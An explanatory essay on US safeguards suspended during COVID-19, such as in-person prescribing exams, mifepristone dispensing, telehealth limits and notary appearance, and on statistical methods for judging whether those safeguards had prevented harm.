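# What temporary emergency rule suspensions reveal about whether technology safeguards mattered

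## What was suspended in 2020 and by what legal means

In the spring of 2020, as COVID-19 spread, governments in the United States set aside hundreds of legal requirements, many of them so that people could see a doctor, get medicine or sign a document without meeting anyone in person. Most of the changes were temporary. Legislators and agencies had written many of these requirements to prevent a specific harm, such as drug addiction, forged signatures or leaked medical records. The suspensions lasted months or years while the risk of those harms remained, so they offer a rare chance to examine whether the rules had been preventing anything.

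A safeguard is a legal requirement meant to prevent a particular harm. Congress created one in the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, after 18-year-old Ryan Haight died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), explains that the Act made at least one in-person evaluation a condition of a valid internet prescription for controlled substances, the drugs whose supply federal law restricts because people misuse them. The DEA, which polices that supply, is concerned about overdose and also diversion, which means passing a prescribed drug to someone it was not prescribed for or supplying it without a legitimate medical purpose.

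Notarization has a similar safeguard. A notary is an official who witnesses signatures on documents such as property deeds and powers of attorney. State laws traditionally required signers to appear in person so that the notary could check their identity documents and watch them sign. This was meant to stop impostors from signing away someone else's house. A notary in the same room may also notice that a signer is confused or that a relative is speaking for them.

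### The legal forms

Officials had several ways to suspend a safeguard, that is, to lift it temporarily. *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, distinguishes changes to a standard itself, changes to whom it covers (through waivers or exemptions), and changes in enforcement. The method determined who could use the suspension, which duties they still had, and how the suspension ended.

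In a waiver, an authority formally suspends a requirement, usually under emergency powers granted by statute. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, had long paid for telehealth (medical care by video or telephone) only under narrow conditions. The Secretary of Health and Human Services waived many of those conditions in March 2020, according to *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth*, a guide from the health policy research organization KFF. The waiver was due to expire with the public health emergency, but Congress extended it several times.

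Those extensions made the waiver depend on Congress renewing it on time. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and the old limits on where patients could be, which clinicians could bill and what technology they could use returned. Congress restored the waiver on November 12 and authorized payment for visits during the lapse, according to the American College of Physicians' *ACP Telehealth Best Practices Overview*. A second, shorter lapse began on January 30, 2026. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* reports that the law ending it also applied retroactively and extended the waiver to December 31, 2027.

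Regulators first suspended the in-person examination requirement for controlled drugs under an exception in the law, then through temporary rules, which are regulations with their own end dates. The Ryan Haight Act lists seven forms of telemedicine that need no prior examination, including one for public health emergencies, and in March 2020 the DEA let prescribers rely on that one. Because the exception would end with the emergency, the DEA and the federal agency for addiction and mental health services issued four successive temporary rules to keep the arrangement in place, as DEA (2026) explained when it announced a permanent replacement on December 2, 2026. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the temporary authority lasts until August 15, so prescribers have seven and a half months to switch.

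Under enforcement discretion, a rule stays in force, but the agency announces that it will not penalize breaches. Federal rules required patients to receive mifepristone, the first drug in the usual two-drug medication abortion, in person. In a letter of April 12, 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2021) told the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists that it intended to exercise enforcement discretion over that requirement for the rest of the emergency. The policy protected clinics that mailed the pills only if they met the other conditions of the drug's safety program, such as certification of the prescriber.

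A court had already lifted the same requirement once. According to the FDA chronology in U.S. Pharmacist's *FDA Explains Changes in the Mifepristone REMS Program*, an injunction barred the agency from enforcing in-person dispensing from July 13, 2020 until January 12, 2021. The requirement then applied again for three months, so the pandemic was not one continuous period without the safeguard.

Agencies can also start and withdraw enforcement discretion quickly. On March 26, 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would not seek civil penalties from firms that missed routine pollution monitoring, sampling, reporting or training because of the pandemic. Shoshana Weissmann and Philip Wallach note in Brookings' *Taking stock of COVID-19 deregulation* that the policy did not excuse crimes. The EPA ended it on August 31, after protests and a lawsuit. Because enforcement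 discretion leaves the rule in place, cautious firms and clinics may keep complying, so behavior can change less than the announcement allows.

Most suspensions of state-law safeguards came through governors' orders. *A Fresh Start* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer, 2022) reports that in 2015, 36 states and the District of Columbia required a face-to-face meeting before a provider could write any prescription. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended his state's requirement. The federal government had meanwhile agreed to pay doctors in federal health programs for telemedicine in states where they held no license. But the paper notes that state law made this change moot in many places, so a patient could be unable to use the federal waiver because the governor had not acted. Notaries also work under state law, so the decision to let them witness signatures over video fell mainly to governors.

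### Where the main suspensions stand

Under the methadone rules in the table, most patients had to take the medicine, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction, at a clinic while staff watched. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets privacy and security standards for medical information, and before 2020 it ruled out many everyday video apps for medical visits. State licensing laws generally barred doctors from treating patients in states where they had no license.

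| Safeguard | Suspended from | Legal form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person examination before prescribing controlled drugs | March 2020 | Emergency exception in the statute, then four temporary rules | Replaced by a special registration from January 1, 2027; temporary authority ends August 15, 2027 |
| Supervised dosing of methadone | March 2020 | Waiver, through exemptions granted to states | Made permanent in modified form in 2024 |
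| In-person dispensing of mifepristone | July 2020; again from April 2021 | Court injunction, then enforcement discretion | Made permanent in 2023; under FDA review |
| Medicare limits on where and by whom telehealth is given | March 2020 | Statutory waiver, extended by Congress | Extended through December 31, 2027 |
| State license for out-of-state clinicians | March 2020 onward | Governors' orders and state waivers | Mostly ended; some states have permanent versions |
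| HIPAA standards for video visits | March 2020 | Enforcement discretion | Ended in 2023 |
| Appearing in person before a notary | March 2020 onward | Mainly governors' orders | Emergency orders ended; most states now have remote online notarization laws |

Remote online notarization, in the last row, means notarizing an electronic document over video under a law that usually requires identity checks and a recording.

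Permanent changes to the rules for mifepristone could still be reversed. Abortion opponents have pressed the Trump administration to bring back restrictions on the drug, and several states are suing over it. ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026) reported in October that the FDA expected to finish a safety study by mid-December and report by March 2027, after which it will decide whether to impose new restrictions. The Supreme Court has blocked changes to the drug's terms in the meantime.

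### How many rules, and who counted

Nobody has a definitive count of the rules suspended in 2020. McLaughlin and colleagues proposed that a commission compile an authoritative inventory. Without one, most of the totals come from groups that wanted the rules repealed.

Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, kept a running list of suspended rules. An early version, *Updated List*, had 261 federal, state and local entries. The group invited readers to email more examples, and the list had grown to 561 by the time Reason, a libertarian magazine, published *The Pandemic Is a Reminder That Many Regulations Are Both Costly*. The entries ranged from health care rules to rules on cocktails to go and marriage by video. *Free to Prosper*, a program for the incoming Congress from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the highest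 total, more than 800 at all levels of government. Idaho alone counted more than 150 regulations that its agencies had waived.

These tallies count official actions, which vary widely in scope. One entry might free every Medicare patient in the country from a restriction, while another might let a single state's restaurants deliver wine. Many of the actions had nothing to do with safeguards. The examples from McLaughlin and colleagues include tariff exemptions for medical gloves and gowns, and suspensions of laws that require hospitals to get state permission to add beds. They also include the Transportation Security Administration's decision to exempt hand sanitizer from the 3.4-ounce limit on liquids in airline cabins, which is a safeguard against explosives.

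The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes a weak comparison when it plays down its count of 800 waived rules by setting it against "more than 1.1 million individual regulations" in the federal code. The larger number closely matches one from RegData, a project at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which found 1,078,213 "regulatory restrictions" in the code at the end of 2019 by counting words such as "shall" and "must". A single waived rule can contain dozens of those words, and many of the 800 were state or local rules that are not in the federal code.

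GAO surveyed 24 major federal agencies in October 2021, and 23 reported using regulatory flexibilities in response to COVID-19, most of them more often than before the pandemic. The survey shows how widespread the practice was in the federal government, but because it counted agencies instead of rules, it doesn't show how many safeguards were suspended or for how many people.

### Two readings of the same events

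The lists came with the argument, made by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that if a rule was not needed during the crisis, "it was probably never needed in the first place". The institute ran a 2020 campaign called #NeverNeeded and compared regulations to fleas, which a large dog can carry in large numbers until it falls sick. Americans for Tax Reform made the same argument in a letter praising President Trump, and called most of the waived rules "never necessary".

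McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer, writing as researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, offer a reason why useless rules would survive until a pandemic exposed them. Established firms gain from rules that keep competitors out, and they are fewer and better organized than the consumers those rules hurt. Agencies seldom review old rules, and their staff have careers invested in them. On this account, suspending a rule is often close to officially admitting that it was failing the public. McLaughlin and colleagues would therefore reverse the burden of proof and keep each rule suspended until someone plausibly shows that restoring it serves a legitimate public purpose. Idaho's governor, Brad Little, had already ordered something similar in June 2020. His order created a "rebuttable presumption" that the waived regulations were unnecessary or counterproductive in normal times,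 meaning that this would be assumed until someone brought evidence against it.

Yet the same paper concedes that suspension "does not automatically mean it was a bad rule". The slogan depends on inferring that a suspended rule was a bad one, which is doubtful in a pandemic. Requiring a clinic visit is riskier when the patient may be infected in the waiting room. The FDA gave that reason in its mifepristone letter, saying that a trip to the clinic solely to collect the drug could expose patients and staff to COVID-19. An official can consistently waive the visit in April 2020 and require it in 2024.

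That is roughly how Weissmann and Wallach saw many of the changes. They were fellows at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, when they wrote for Brookings. They were not opposed to deregulation, and thought federal agencies had, if anything, moved too slowly on virus testing. But they warned against lumping together all the changes made during the pandemic. Some deregulation, such as looser fuel-efficiency standards for cars, had been in preparation for years. They considered other changes, including the EPA's enforcement memo, "fairly normal attempts to adapt" to risky conditions, and did not find the memo especially troubling so long as it was temporary.

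On May 19, 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to use their emergency powers to help the economy recover as well as to fight the virus. He also told them to assess their temporary measures, and the Federal Register's *Regulatory Relief to Support Economic Recovery* (2020) sought public comment on that assessment in November. After the May order, a waiver no longer implied that the rule had hindered the medical response.

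A better version of the "never needed" argument starts from results. Supporters of a bill by Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reasoned that if medicine and transport had worked well under the waivers, Congress should repeal the underlying rules. Whether they worked well can be checked, but only if someone was tracking the harm.

Pollution often went unmeasured while the rules were suspended, so even a refinery's owners might not have known what it was emitting. *Pandemic Spawns Dangerous Relaxation of Environmental Regulations*, an op-ed from The Revelator about the EPA's memo, cites press reports of more than 3,000 waiver requests from polluters. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, republished it. The figure counts requests rather than rules, so it isn't comparable to the 561 or the 800. Many oil and gas companies hurried to suspend their leak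 checks. North Dakota let a gas plant stop sampling groundwater at a site where 837,000 gallons of liquid natural gas had leaked over five years, and Michigan let several cities delay testing drinking water for lead. More than 50 of the exempted facilities had troubling records of violations before the pandemic.

The op-ed also claims that the waivers increased pollution, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the full damage may never be known. The complaint is the better-supported point because the suspended safeguard was the monitoring itself, so a lack of reported problems in summer 2020 is not evidence that the monitoring was useless. Medicine and notarization were different because pharmacies kept recording prescriptions, coroners kept certifying overdose deaths and county offices kept registering deeds, whether or not anyone had met the patient or signer in person.

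## How a suspended rule can test a safeguard

Death certificates, prescription records and deed registers show how much harm occurred while a safeguard was off. To judge the safeguard, a researcher also needs to know how much harm would have occurred in the same months if it had stayed on. Nobody can observe that second number, which statisticians call the counterfactual. The safeguard's effect is the difference between the two numbers, so a study's accuracy depends on how well it estimates the counterfactual.

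Governments did not suspend rules for randomly chosen groups in 2020, so researchers have to rely on natural experiments. Craig (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions*, defines these as events outside researchers' control that divide populations into exposed and unexposed groups. *Reforms as Experiments*, by the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1969), was an early statement of how to learn from such events. Campbell urged governments to treat new policies as trials and to keep, change or drop them according to the results. He wrote mainly about measures that governments introduce, whereas a suspension tests the effect of removing one. If the safeguard was working, harm should rise when it is suspended.

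Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. After a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff imposed severe penalties, and deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year. Ribicoff credited the program with saving 40 lives. But deaths had swung by similar amounts in earlier years, and Ribicoff had acted after an unusually bad one. A more ordinary year tends to follow an extreme one whatever the government does, a pattern known as regression to the mean. Campbell also found that Connecticut's death rate had been climbing relative to neighboring states' before the crackdown, then fell faster than theirs through 1959. He concluded that the crackdown had some effect, but that at least part of the first year's drop would have happened anyway.

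The suspensions of 2020 mostly avoid Ribicoff's problem, because officials were responding to a virus, not to a spike in forged deeds or diverted pills. Their main problem is that so much else changed in the same month.

### One safeguard or all of them

Most harms have more than one safeguard against them. A safeguard's marginal effect is the additional harm it prevents when all the others stay in place, which can be much smaller than the harm all the safeguards prevent together.

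Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to get a controlled drug to sell it. An in-person examination catches 60% of them, and a pharmacist's check of a prescription database catches 80% of those who reach the pharmacist. With both checks in place, 400 people pass the examination and 80 get the drug. If the state suspends only the examination, 200 get the drug. If it suspends both checks, all 1,000 do.

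The marginal effect of the examination is therefore 120 cases, and the marginal effect of the database check is 320, because 400 people would get the drug without it. Together the two checks prevent 920 cases, but their marginal effects add up to only 440 because each check catches many of the people the other would have caught. A study of the suspended examination estimates the 120. That estimate might justify dropping the examination while the database check works. But if a legislature tested each check separately, found each effect tolerable and repealed both, cases would rise from 80 to 1,000.

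Governments also suspended or imposed several rules at once, so a researcher may make the opposite error and credit one rule with the effect of the whole package. *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies* (Goodman-Bacon and Marcus, 2020) gives the example of Madrid, where officials encouraged social distancing, closed schools, banned public events and imposed a lockdown between March 9 and March 14, 2020. A researcher cannot separate the effect of the lockdown from the effects of the other measures using infection counts from Madrid alone.

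### Comparing a place with its own past

An interrupted time series uses a place's own history to estimate what would have happened without a rule change. The researcher fits a trend to the months before the change, extends it forward, and measures how far the later months depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. From 59 months of hospital records, they estimated that admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, fell by 11%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 7.5% to 13.6%. It widened to about 5% to 16% once they allowed for the seasons and for extra variation in the counts.

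The standard equation, in the form that Lopez Bernal and colleagues' 2020 corrigendum gives, is:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Applied to a suspension, Yₜ is the amount of harm in month t, T is the number of months since the records begin, and T₀ is the month the suspension starts. Xₜ is 0 before the suspension and 1 once it starts. β₀ is the starting level of harm and β₁ is its monthly change under the old rule, so the counterfactual is the line β₀ + β₁T extended past T₀. β₂ is the level change, an immediate jump or drop in harm when the suspension starts. β₃ is the slope change, the difference in harm's monthly change from then on. After m months of suspension, the estimated effect is β₂ + β₃m.

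The corrigendum fixed an error that matters for studying suspended safeguards. The last term of the 2016 equation used T instead of T − T₀, so β₂ measured the gap between the two trend lines at month zero, long before the rule changed. In an invented series, harm holds steady at 100 cases a month for 36 months, then climbs by 2 a month once the suspension begins. The corrected equation gives a level change of 0 and a slope change of 2. The original gives the same slope change but a β₂ of −72, which a reader could easily mistake for a sudden fall in harm.

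Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide before looking at the outcomes whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or a delay. Picking the best-fitting shape afterwards makes them more likely to mistake chance for an effect. When an examination rule is suspended, careless prescribing by doctors already in practice would probably show up as a jump, while new companies set up to exploit the suspension would show up as a change of slope.

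The method works best when nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time, but in March 2020 nearly everything did. *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities* gives a hypothetical example of how this can mislead. In the example, stay-at-home orders are useless, but the national emergency declaration of March 13 leads some counties to issue them and millions of people everywhere to become more careful. Infections then fall in the counties with orders, and a before-and-after study of those counties would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the orders caused the drop.

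### Comparing places that did and did not suspend the rule

Difference-in-differences takes the counterfactual from somewhere else. The researcher measures the change in a place that suspended the rule and subtracts the change over the same period in a place that kept it. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design for research without random assignment. For a state A that suspended the rule and a state B that did not, with Ȳ standing for average harm, the formula is:

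Effect = (Ȳ_A,after − Ȳ_A,before) − (Ȳ_B,after − Ȳ_B,before)

Suppose a lockdown freezes the housing market in two states. State A lets notaries witness signatures over video, while state B still requires signers to appear in person. The figures in the table are invented.

| Forged deeds recorded in a year (invented) | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, rule suspended | 40 | 30 | −10 |
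| State B, rule kept | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +10 |

Forged deeds fell by a quarter in state A, from 40 to 30, while the personal appearance rule was suspended. They fell by 20 in state B, which kept the rule. Assuming forgery in state A would also have fallen by 20 with the rule in place, the state would have recorded 20 forged deeds instead of 30, so the suspension added 10. Without the comparison to state B, the fall in state A would suggest that personal appearance had never mattered.

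The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the states, such as state A's lower starting level, and anything that changed both states equally, such as the frozen market. The remaining difference is the effect of the suspension only if the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus call this the common trends assumption. A researcher cannot prove it, but can check whether the two states moved together in earlier years.

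The answer also depends on whether "in parallel" refers to absolute numbers or percentages. Forgery in state B fell by 20 deeds, or 40%. If forgery in state A would have fallen by the same percentage without the suspension, the state would have recorded 24 forged deeds, so the suspension added only 6. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus point out that trends that are parallel in absolute numbers generally can't also be parallel in percentages, so researchers have to choose one and defend it. Both assumptions imply harm in this example, but when the true effect is small, the choice can determine whether researchers find any.

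### When "no harm found" means too little data

Studies of rare harms often find no statistically significant effect, and readers often take that as proof of safety. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) looked at projects that counted a replication as successful when neither the original experiment nor the repeat found a significant effect. They note that researchers can almost always achieve this kind of success if their samples are small enough.

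*SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for officials, calls it a mistake to report inconclusive evidence as evidence of "no effect". One of Halsey's remedies is to look at the confidence interval. If a study of a suspended safeguard estimates no change in overdose deaths, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 20% rise, it has not ruled out a 20% rise. Another of his remedies is an equivalence test, in which the researcher must say how large an effect would matter and then show that the data exclude an effect that large.

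Sometimes a study records no harmful events at all. There is a quick way to work out how much risk such a clean record still allows, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 and called the rule of three. Let p be the true risk of harm in each case. One case passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

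(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

A clinic that treats 3,000 patients without an examination and sees no overdoses can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If doctors across the country treated 5 million patients the same way, that risk would mean 5,000 overdoses.

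*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the surgeons had reported a blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The data still allowed for a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The approximation is good even for small groups. For 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

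The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, so 3,000 patients from one careful clinic reveal less about a whole state than 3,000 from many clinics. The rule also gives only an upper bound on the risk while the safeguard is off. It doesn't show whether that risk has risen, which is usually the question. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast dye for X-rays. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known rate. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to bring the bound down to the old rate.

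Winkler and colleagues object to using the bound as an estimate, because it is a worst case and ignores what people already knew. They started by expecting the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their best estimate of the risk was 0.022% and their upper bound was 0.11%.

The rate of harm before a suspension comes from years when the safeguard was in force. A researcher who expects roughly the same rate without the safeguard has already assumed that it did little, which is the point in dispute. It would be safer to publish the result under several starting assumptions, including one in which the safeguard had been preventing a lot of harm.

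### What can distort the answer

More data will not fix a biased comparison. Campbell listed nine threats to the conclusion that a policy caused a change, and six more to applying the result elsewhere. He also held that critics must offer a plausible alternative, writing that "the mere possibility of some alternative explanation is not enough." Six alternative explanations are plausible for the suspensions of 2020.

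The pandemic itself changed many of the outcomes. Isolation and lost work may increase overdoses, and blaming that increase on the suspension makes the safeguard look more useful than it was. Closed offices may reduce forgery, which makes the safeguard look useless. A comparison group helps only if the pandemic affected both places alike. Callaway and Li (2021) explain in *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* that difference-in-differences can give wrong results when the outcome also depends on local COVID-19 case numbers.

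Doctors, notaries and patients may not have used their new freedom. Suppose that suspending a rule adds 5 overdoses per 1,000 patients at clinics that change their practice, but only one clinic in five does. The statewide rate will rise by only 1 per 1,000. Because low uptake pulls the estimate toward zero, a researcher should first measure how much behavior changed. Campbell did this for Connecticut by checking that license suspensions for speeding had jumped. He also warned that a gradual change can't be distinguished from other slow changes in the background, which is a problem when clinics change their practice one at a time.

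Measured harm also stays low when other safeguards substitute for the suspended rule, whether they were already in place or officials added them during the suspension. For example, when the FDA stopped enforcing the in-person dispensing requirement for mifepristone, it still required prescribers to be certified. A low figure can then be a correct estimate of the effect of suspending that one rule, but it doesn't show what would happen if the substitutes were gone too.

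Bad actors need time to enter a market. Someone who wants to run a fraudulent online clinic has to recruit prescribers, advertise and find pharmacies that will fill the orders, which may not be worth the trouble if the suspension expires in ninety days. Studies of the first few months will therefore tend to understate the harm of a permanent repeal. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus similarly warn that lockdowns take time to affect case counts, so finding no short-run effect does not mean that a policy has none. In an interrupted time series, late entry would appear in the slope, β₃, but only if the researcher follows the outcome for long enough.

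The people harmed may not be in the dataset. For example, a study that follows a clinic's patients will miss a teenager who takes a pill that one of them sold, and a survey of people who used a video notary will miss a homeowner whose signature an impostor forged. These omissions make the safeguard look less useful. Harm that crosses a state line also biases a difference-in-differences study, because it raises the count in the comparison state and shrinks the measured gap.

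The suspension may also halt the reporting of harm, as it did when the EPA stopped penalizing missed pollution monitoring. A count of zero is then very weak evidence that no harm occurred. In an example from *Missing data as data*, if 99% of a city's residents report that they were not burgled, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from 10% of residents would be much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends two questions for drug trials with no recorded side effects, and they also apply to suspended rules: how thoroughly did the researchers look for harm, and how many people did they follow, for how long?

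Changes in record-keeping can also make an effect appear where there is none. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had reformed the record-keeping and officers began to log complaints that had previously gone unrecorded. Recorded killings, which are harder to leave out, hardly changed. Campbell recommended using several independent measures for this reason. For a suspended safeguard, the best measure is one collected by people the suspension does not affect, such as coroners.

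Goodman-Bacon and Marcus advise researchers to state the likely direction of each remaining bias. When a safeguard is suspended, the pandemic's influence can run in either direction, but low uptake, remaining substitutes, slow entry, missing victims and lost reports all tend to hide harm. If a study finds an increase in harm despite these biases, the true increase is probably larger than the estimate. A finding of no increase is convincing only if the researcher can show that people used the suspension, that enough time passed and that harm was still being recorded.

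### Reversals and staggered endings

A suspension also ends, which gives researchers a second test. If harm rises when the safeguard is suspended and falls when it returns, anyone who attributes the rise to the pandemic must also explain the fall and its timing. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list this among the ways to strengthen an interrupted time series.

Some places ended their suspensions early, such as the states that opted out of the looser methadone rules, and some payments lapsed, as Medicare's did for telehealth in the autumn of 2025. The Medicare lapse is useful as a test because it happened when Congress missed a deadline, so its timing did not depend on patients' health. When officials choose to restore a rule, they may be reacting to a bad year. This creates the same problem as in Ribicoff's case, because the restored safeguard gets credit for a decline that would have happened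 without it.

Staggered endings also help rule out other explanations. Suppose three states restore the same rule in June, October and the following March. A new wave of the virus or a change in federal benefits would reach all three at about the same time. If harm declines in each state shortly after it restores the rule, any other explanation would require three separate coincidences. Campbell valued the variety of state laws for this reason, although he also called it wasteful and unjust.

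The comparison needs care, however, because the benefits of a restored rule may build up slowly. Suppose harm in the June state is still falling by 5 cases a month when the October state restores its rule, and harm in the October state then starts to fall by 5 cases a month too. A researcher who uses the June state as the comparison will subtract one fall from the other and find no effect. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus recommend a method that avoids this by comparing each state only with states that have not yet made the change.

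Some harm also outlasts the suspension. A patient who became addicted while the examination rule was off does not recover on the day it returns, and a stolen house may already have a new owner. The *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers methods for studying policies that switch on and off. Some assume no carryover, meaning that past exposure does not affect later outcomes. Others allow carryover for a limited time or without limit, but their results are harder to interpret. Because the methods estimate different quantities, two sound studies of the same reversal can produce figures that are not comparable. If harm stays high after the rule returns, that is therefore only weak evidence that the safeguard was useless, whereas a prompt fall in new cases is good evidence that it worked.

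Campbell thought governments should plan such tests instead of waiting for accidents. Few reforms can start everywhere on the same day, so he proposed deliberately staggering them and drawing lots to decide which places go first. A governor could restore a suspended rule county by county in the same way. The early counties would be the experimental group and the late ones the controls, provided that officials kept equally good records in both. Regulators could also test AI rules this way.

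## Seeing the patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs

Long before the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, American law required every prescription for a controlled drug to have a legitimate medical purpose. To convict a doctor under that rule, prosecutors had to show that the prescription had no such purpose, which usually meant arguing about what the doctor knew. The Act gave them a simpler fact to prove. DEA explains that the Act made it a violation in itself to prescribe a controlled drug over the internet without at least one in-person evaluation.

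The in-person examination was supposed to establish a genuine relationship between doctor and patient. The doctor can check the patient's identity and approximate age, and can measure their blood pressure before prescribing a stimulant. Injection marks, intoxication and withdrawal are also easier to notice in person than on video. The requirement slows prescribing too, because a doctor can see only so many people in a day and patients have to live near enough to come in. A company therefore cannot lawfully supply the whole country from a website.

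Yet the Act requires only one examination. According to the *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), from the DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a clinician who has evaluated a patient in person can prescribe controlled drugs to that patient remotely indefinitely, even if the visit was years ago and about something else. A doctor who once treated a man's sprained ankle could later start him on Adderall, a stimulant, by video, if he had a medical need for it. Many telehealth prescriptions were therefore legal before 2020, and studies that compare telehealth with office visits do not necessarily test the examination rule.

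### What the suspension allowed

Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II holds the riskiest drugs that doctors may prescribe, including Adderall and strong opioid painkillers. Schedules III to V hold drugs that lawmakers consider less dangerous, such as the sedative Valium. In two March 2020 letters, the DEA allowed clinicians to prescribe any drug in Schedules II to V after a video visit, even if they had never met the patient in person. For drugs in Schedules III to V that treat opioid addiction, a telephone call was enough. Prescriptions still needed a legitimate medical purpose and had to comply with state law.

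In March 2023, with the public health emergency about to end, the DEA and HHS proposed permanent rules that would have kept some of these freedoms and withdrawn others. The agencies received 38,369 comments, many asking for changes, and extended the suspension instead.

| Temporary rule | Published | Suspension extended to |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 10, 2023 | November 11, 2023, plus a year for patients already in remote care |
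| Second | October 10, 2023 | December 31, 2024 |
| Third | November 19, 2024 | December 31, 2025 |
| Fourth | December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2026 |

Under the first extension, new patients would have needed an examination from November 2023, while patients who had already started remotely could have gone without one for another year. This would have given researchers a useful comparison, but the second extension canceled the arrangement a month before it was due to begin. The federal suspension began everywhere at once and has never lapsed, so researchers have had no states that kept the federal rule for comparison, and no period in which the rule came back. Most have instead compared patients who used telehealth with patients who did not, and those two groups differ in many ways besides the examination.

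DEA and HHS justified the fourth extension mainly by the disruption that ending the suspension would cause. They cite an unpublished analysis of 44.6 million controlled-drug prescriptions written at 258 organizations in 2024. More than 7 million of them, about 16%, went to patients without a prior in-person evaluation. The agencies also note that when Medicare's telehealth coverage lapsed in autumn 2025, telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the first 17 days. These are good reasons to avoid a sudden cutoff. They show how heavily patients had come to rely on the suspension, but they are little evidence of whether the examinations had been preventing addiction or diversion.

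### Buprenorphine for opioid addiction

Removing the in-person examination had the clearest potential benefit in prescribing buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction to stronger opioids by relieving withdrawal and craving. A person who decides to seek treatment may change their mind before they can get an appointment, and untreated opioid addiction is often fatal. But patients can sell buprenorphine, and a clinician on the telephone may misjudge how ill someone is.

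*Telemedicine Buprenorphine Initiation and Retention in Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Hammerslag, Mack and colleagues, 2023) used 2020 records from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to identify 91,914 people in Kentucky and Ohio who had received buprenorphine. It counted a prescription as telehealth if the patient had a remote visit for opioid addiction in the week before the pharmacy dispensed it. Clinicians quickly took up the new freedom to prescribe remotely. Between the first and second quarters of the year, telehealth's share of new treatments rose from 2.4% to 16.3% in Kentucky and from 1.3% to 15.2% in Ohio.

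The researchers compared outcomes only for people who started treatment between April and September, and followed each person for 90 days. They reported odds ratios adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex, mental health and earlier overdoses. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between people who started treatment by telehealth and those who started it another way.

| Outcome within 90 days | State | All new patients | Adjusted odds ratio for telehealth | 95% confidence interval |
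|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in treatment | Kentucky | 45.0% | 1.13 | 1.01 to 1.27 |
| Still in treatment | Ohio | 28.5% | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |
| Nonfatal overdose | Kentucky | 1.8% | 0.89 | 0.56 to 1.40 |
| Nonfatal overdose | Ohio | 3.6% | 1.08 | 0.83 to 1.41 |

Telehealth patients were slightly more likely to stay in treatment. If 28.5% of Ohio's other patients stayed for 90 days, an odds ratio of 1.19 would mean that about 32% of telehealth patients did. The overdose results are much less precise. At the top of the interval, Ohio's overdose rate would be about 5.0% with telehealth and 3.6% without, or 14 more overdoses per 1,000 people. Hammerslag and colleagues acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect a difference.

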